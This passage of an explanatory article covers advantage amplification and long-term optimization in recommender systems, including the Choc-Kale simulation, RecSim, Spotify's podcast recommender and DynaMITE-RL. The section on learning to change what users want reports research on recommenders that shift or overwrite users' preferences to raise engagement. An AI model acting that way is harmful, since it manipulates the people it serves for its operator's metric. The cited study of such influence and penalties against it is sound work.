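The simulation also covers a much shorter time scale than the problem that motivated it. The user's memory lasts about 10 steps, and the discount factors give horizons of 20 and 100. Five Kales in a row move the simulated user's exposure 41 percent of the way to its upper limit. If her memory lasted 10,000 steps, they would move it only 0.05 percent of the way. So the success of k = 3 and k = 5 gives little guidance on how long a real system would have to hold each action.

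### RecSim

Later in 2019, Ie and colleagues released RecSim, an open-source simulation platform that includes a version of the Choc-Kale environment. Its TemporalAggregationLayer, a reusable component that sits between the environment and any recommendation algorithm, implements both remedies. It calls the algorithm only once every k steps and can also subtract a switching cost from the reward.

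RecSim's algorithms recommend a slate, a list of several items. The available items may change from one step to the next, so the layer repeats an action by recommending the same kind of content rather than exactly the same items. It records the features of the chosen slate and looks for a similar one during the remaining k − 1 steps. The switching cost likewise applies when the features change.

RecSim's tutorial *Developing an Environment* (2019) builds a more elaborate Choc-Kale user. She sees three items at a time and chooses one, usually favoring Choc, and random shocks also affect her satisfaction. Engagement follows a log-normal distribution, in which a few values are very large. In the code, satisfaction multiplies the mean of the logarithm of engagement, so engagement rises exponentially with satisfaction, whereas in the 2019 paper it rises in proportion. Results from the two versions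 are therefore not directly comparable.

The tutorial's code also reverses the effects of kaleness described in its text. According to the text, an item with a kaleness of 1 raises satisfaction and draws little engagement. In the code, such an item lowers satisfaction and draws the level of engagement meant for Choc. The rule for choosing items isn't reversed, so the simulated user tends to pick items that raise her satisfaction. This removes part of the conflict between short-term and long-term engagement that the environment was meant to model.

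## What the method can do for users' long-term outcomes

Advantage amplification helps a system learn how its recommendations affect users over a long period. Whether users benefit depends on what the system is trained to maximize. In the 2019 paper, this is engagement, and satisfaction matters only because satisfied users engage more.

### Engagement or satisfaction

In the Choc-Kale model, maximizing engagement and maximizing satisfaction lead to different choices. Repeating Kale, Kale, Choc earns more engagement than Kale alone, but average satisfaction is 0.70 instead of 0.92. A system that maximized engagement would therefore leave its users less satisfied than it could, even if it had learned the model perfectly.

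A system that maximized long-term engagement would still treat users far better than one that looked only at immediate engagement. The second system would always show Choc, and satisfaction would settle at 0.08. Maximizing long-term engagement closes about three quarters of the gap between that level and the level reached by showing only Kale. Google's decision to show fewer ads after its long-term study suggests that the interests of users and the company can also coincide in practice.

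However, this defence relies on the model's assumption that engagement with every item rises in proportion to satisfaction. Mladenov and colleagues describe satisfaction as only one of several hidden factors that affect engagement, and habit could be another. If some item, unlike any in the Choc-Kale model, made users return out of habit while leaving them less satisfied, long-term engagement would rise as satisfaction fell, and a system that learned long-term effects better would show that item more often.

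An operator that valued satisfaction for its own sake could change the reward to engagement plus w times satisfaction. By direct calculation from the model's equations, w = 2 is enough for three Kales to each Choc to score higher than two, at 4.32 per step against 4.25. With w = 10, Kale alone scores higher than both. Choosing w means judging how much engagement to give up for the user's sake, which click data cannot settle.

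The operator would also need a measure of satisfaction that doesn't come from engagement. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, point out that a service generally can't observe how much a listener enjoyed a playlist. Some services now survey users regularly and use the answers to predict satisfaction, but users may find it hard to answer confidently or precisely.

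Errors in those predictions would affect what the system optimizes for, and repeating actions wouldn't remove them. Suppose the predictions overrate users' satisfaction after Choc so much that Choc looks 0.2 better than Kale at each step, when it is actually worse. Holding each action for five steps would enlarge that false advantage to about 1, so the system would choose the wrong item more consistently.

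### Learning to change what users want

Mladenov and colleagues say that a main promise of reinforcement learning for recommender systems is identifying the user's hidden state and influencing it, for example by creating new interests or improving awareness and satisfaction. But such a system can also learn to create interests that suit its operator.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, explain why a recommender system would have an incentive to change its users' preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because the service has more content for them, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than neutral ones. Ordinary engagement measures don't account for whether a user's preferences stay the same, so a system could overwrite them completely and still score well as long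 as the user remained engaged. As evidence that changes in content affect users' behaviour, Carroll and colleagues cite the same ads and YouTube experiments that motivated advantage amplification.

The objection applies especially to a method for learning slow effects. When single recommendations have advantages too small to detect, an algorithm has trouble learning to influence a user over months. Advantage amplification makes this easier to learn, whether the algorithm ends up improving her satisfaction or manipulating her.

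Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate these shifts before deploying a system. They train a neural network on past interactions to infer a user's current preferences from her history, using an assumed rule for how preferences determine choices. They then simulate how she would interact with a new recommender. The recommender offers items, the model predicts her choice, that choice is added to her history, and the process repeats.

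To judge the result, they compare her simulated preferences with a "safe" course of change. One candidate is the way her preferences would develop if the recommender chose items at random, which they treat as a rough substitute for having no recommender. Their measure of distance is

D = Σₜ E[value of the chosen item under the induced preferences − its value under the safe preferences]

If a user has come to value a provocative clip at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.3 under the random recommender, that step adds 0.6 to the distance.

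In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point, and a short-sighted recommender did the same less strongly. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. On their measure, the reinforcement-learning system scored 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40 percent worse than a system trained with a penalty for unsafe shifts. The penalized system still generated engagement.

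These users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. Their penalty can discourage welcome changes too. A listener who discovers jazz through a good recommender may develop a taste she would never have developed from random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback because they consider it safer to flag too many shifts than too few.

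Avoiding long-term optimization doesn't solve the problem either, because even short-sighted systems can change users in systematic and undesirable ways, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. In the Choc-Kale model, for example, the short-sighted policy drives satisfaction to its lowest level, though it isn't designed to.

A harder problem is deciding whether to count the preferences a person had before the influence or the ones she has afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes this problem explicit by replacing the single reward function of a standard decision problem with a family of them, R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. The same event can then be good under one θ and bad under another. The paper argues that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable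 influence in such settings. Mladenov and colleagues avoid the problem because their reward is always engagement, whatever the user comes to want.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence without first deciding which preferences are right. It compares how a person's preferences would develop under the proposed system and under a baseline, then sets a maximum shift for any single step and a budget for the total shift over a longer period. When preferences can't be observed directly, designers can compare the choices people would make in a fixed situation. For slow influence, the budget matters more than the limit on single steps. If each recommendation shifts a preference by 0.0001, none exceeds a limit of 0.001 per step, but 10,000 recommendations in the same direction can shift it by 1.

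Users may also protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model people who know that content influences them. They compare users who keep their consumption fixed with users who reduce it, either steadily or in response to changes in their opinions. They show that cutting back can prevent or limit unwanted shifts while users still get value from the service. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies similar users in a social network, where the platform also uses their connections to make its recommendations more persuasive. This defence requires users to notice the influence, which is difficult if it builds up over tens of thousands of recommendations.

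### Boutilier's own views

Boutilier had raised the question of long-term effects before the 2019 paper, in the abstract of a keynote talk, *Toward User-Centric Recommender Systems* (Boutilier, 2018). He wrote that the wider access provided by AI had undoubtedly improved some aspects of social welfare. But he thought recommenders still had limited ability to personalize and to engage users meaningfully, and that their effect on long-term behaviour was poorly understood. He listed tools for improving them, including reinforcement learning with hidden-state models, asking users about their preferences, and behavioural economics.

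In a 2023 paper, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz argue that most recommender systems optimize the immediate response of individual users, which significantly reduces users' long-term utility. They propose a remedy that takes into account everyone the system affects, including the people who make the content.

They illustrate this with eight users and two creators. Five users prefer the first creator, some only slightly, and three prefer the second. A creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves the platform. If the system gives every user her favorite, the second creator leaves, and three users then get content they like much less. If the system instead sends the second creator one user who is nearly indifferent between the two, both creators stay. That user loses a little, but the three who prefer the second creator gain a lot. Learning each user's long-term response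 separately, as in the Choc-Kale model, wouldn't reveal this gain, because it goes to users other than the one who received the recommendation.

In the 2023 paper, Boutilier and colleagues also question whether a user's benefit is the sum of her responses to single items. They note that the simplest model of preference, taken literally, would have a music service play a listener's favorite song forever. People may value variety, and may see a long run of mildly engaging videos as a waste of time. In the 2019 paper, by contrast, they add up engagement step by step.

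Boutilier and colleagues observe that users often lack fully formed preferences, especially for unfamiliar items, so using a recommender partly shapes what they like. They want designers to state explicitly how a system should trade off different people's interests, using what economists call a social choice function, which could include penalties for effects such as polarization. They stress that the framework can't determine the right trade-offs. *Recommender Ecosystems*, a 2024 version of the paper, again calls for modeling the incentives of everyone involved.

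### Spotify's podcast recommender

Advantage amplification enlarges the effect that the algorithm has to detect. Spotify took another approach to long horizons on a live service, which was to measure a narrower effect. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) compares measuring a single recommendation's effect on months of listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifetime health. The paper reports that even when Spotify makes a large and lasting change to its recommendations, a large A/B test often can't distinguish the effect from ordinary variation in behaviour.

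If a lasting change of policy is often hard to detect, using advantage amplification in practice to repeat an action three or five times is unlikely to have a detectable effect. Larger experiments can reduce random variation, but not belief-state error.

Maystre and colleagues therefore predict whether a user will keep returning to the particular show that the system recommends. For shows she has never tried, the score is

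probability that she listens × (1 + expected number of later days on which she returns)

The probability comes from an existing model. To predict the number of return days, which they call stickiness, they fit a regression to data on everyone who discovered the show anywhere in the app at least 60 days earlier. The regression's input is a numerical profile of each listener's tastes.

Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of trying one show and would return on two days if she did. She has a 6 percent chance of trying another and would return on nine days if she did. The shows score 0.30 and 0.60, so the system recommends the second, although she is less likely to try it.

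The formula's two main simplifying assumptions are that recommending one show doesn't affect how much the user listens to others, and that her later listening doesn't depend on how she found the show. In illustrative offline experiments, Maystre and colleagues found that this structure reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 compared with a generic method.

Maystre and colleagues compared the system with one that maximized the chance of an immediate listen. In one test, each user saw a single personalized recommendation on a home-screen banner, chosen from 3 to 74 shows depending on the country. The researchers followed users' listening for 60 days. In a larger nine-week test, they ranked a whole row of recommendations drawn from tens of thousands of shows.

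| Test | Measure | Change from the short-term system |
|---|---|---|
| Single banner | Minutes spent on the recommended show in 60 days | +81% |
| Single banner | Days on which users listened to that show | +32% |
| Row of recommendations | All podcast minutes in week 8 | +1.7% |
| Row of recommendations | Minutes from newly discovered podcasts in six weeks | +6.2% |
| Row of recommendations | Users who made a lasting discovery in six weeks | +5.4% |

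The 81 percent figure is much larger because it covers only one show per user, and only the 63 percent of users for whom the competing systems didn't all pick the same show. Fewer people tried the recommended show than under the short-term system, but those who did listened to it much more. The predictions of return days also closely matched the actual numbers, even though most of the training data came from elsewhere in the app. In the larger test, the gains took many weeks to appear in full, so an early measurement would have understated them.

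The method would miss the kind of harm that the Choc-Kale model describes. Showing Choc reduces engagement with everything the user sees later, but Spotify's formula assumes there are no such effects on other items. A podcast that users kept returning to would score well even if it gradually made them less satisfied with the service. The larger test partly checks for this because it measures all podcast listening, but it doesn't measure music listening.

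The reward in Spotify's system counts the days on which a user listens to a show, and Maystre and colleagues use this count as their measure of long-term satisfaction. So using the system also doesn't show whether engagement is the right objective.

### DynaMITE-RL

A system can also try to estimate the hidden state more accurately, as Liang and colleagues do by dividing experience into sessions. The system can't observe when one session ends and the next begins, such as when a viewer who has wanted action films for several evenings loses interest in them.

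Their algorithm modifies an earlier one, VariBAD, which assumes that the hidden state never changes during a task. The changes work as follows:

- Within a session, new observations should bring the estimate closer to the one the system reaches at the session's end, so training penalizes any movement away from it.
- At the start of a new session, the system uses its last estimate and what it has learned about how hidden states follow one another.
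- During training, the system reconstructs only the events of the current session, because events from other sessions may reflect a different hidden state.

Liang and colleagues compared DynaMITE-RL with five other algorithms on six simulated tasks, and it achieved the highest return on all of them. On a small grid where the rewarded location changed between sessions, it scored 42.9, against 38.5 for the next best. In a task where a robot arm had to scratch an itch that moved along a person's arm, it scored 231.2 against 114.6. When they trained it on previously collected data, removing the part that learns how hidden states follow one another lowered the score on the itch task from 225.5 to 74.1.

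The benefit depends on the hidden state staying fixed for a while. When Liang and colleagues made the state change more often, DynaMITE-RL's lead over VariBAD grew at first, but it disappeared when the state changed at every step. Satisfaction in the Choc-Kale model also changes at every step, but if it changes slowly, it might stay close enough to fixed within a short session for the method to help.

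A more basic difference is that in Liang and colleagues' model, the next hidden state depends on the previous one and not on the system's actions. That suits a viewer whose mood changes for reasons unrelated to the recommendations, but it omits the 2019 paper's central effect, in which recommendations gradually raise or lower satisfaction. DynaMITE-RL could therefore help a system respond to users' changing states, but without an extension it couldn't plan how to improve them. Liang and colleagues name recommender systems as a future application.

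### Errors that persist in live systems

Recent work suggests that errors in estimating users' preferences remain a problem, and that a system's own recommendations can preserve them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines this in a field experiment. If a system underestimates how much a user likes a category, it rarely shows her anything from it. She then has few chances to reveal her interest, so the system gets little data that would correct its estimate.

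A temporary intervention can break this cycle. When the feed shows more of the neglected category for a while, the system updates its estimate from the user's responses, and the feed can stay different after the intervention ends. Holding an action for several steps might have a similar effect, since five cooking videos in a row reveal more about someone's interest in cooking than one.

This feedback also makes long-term effects harder to interpret. If engagement keeps rising after a change to the feed, the users may have changed, or the system may have learned more about users who stayed the same. The post-period in Google's ads study ruled out the second explanation. A test of advantage amplification on a system that keeps learning would need a similar precaution.

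Mladenov and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users and left real-world experiments to future work, so their results can't establish that it improves engagement or satisfaction for real people. A live test would also give some users a run of items they dislike or that do them no good, because the system holds each exploratory choice for several steps. Boutilier and colleagues raise this problem for exploration in general, since a poor recommendation is bad for the user who receives it, while much of the benefit may go to others whose preferences the system can then predict better.
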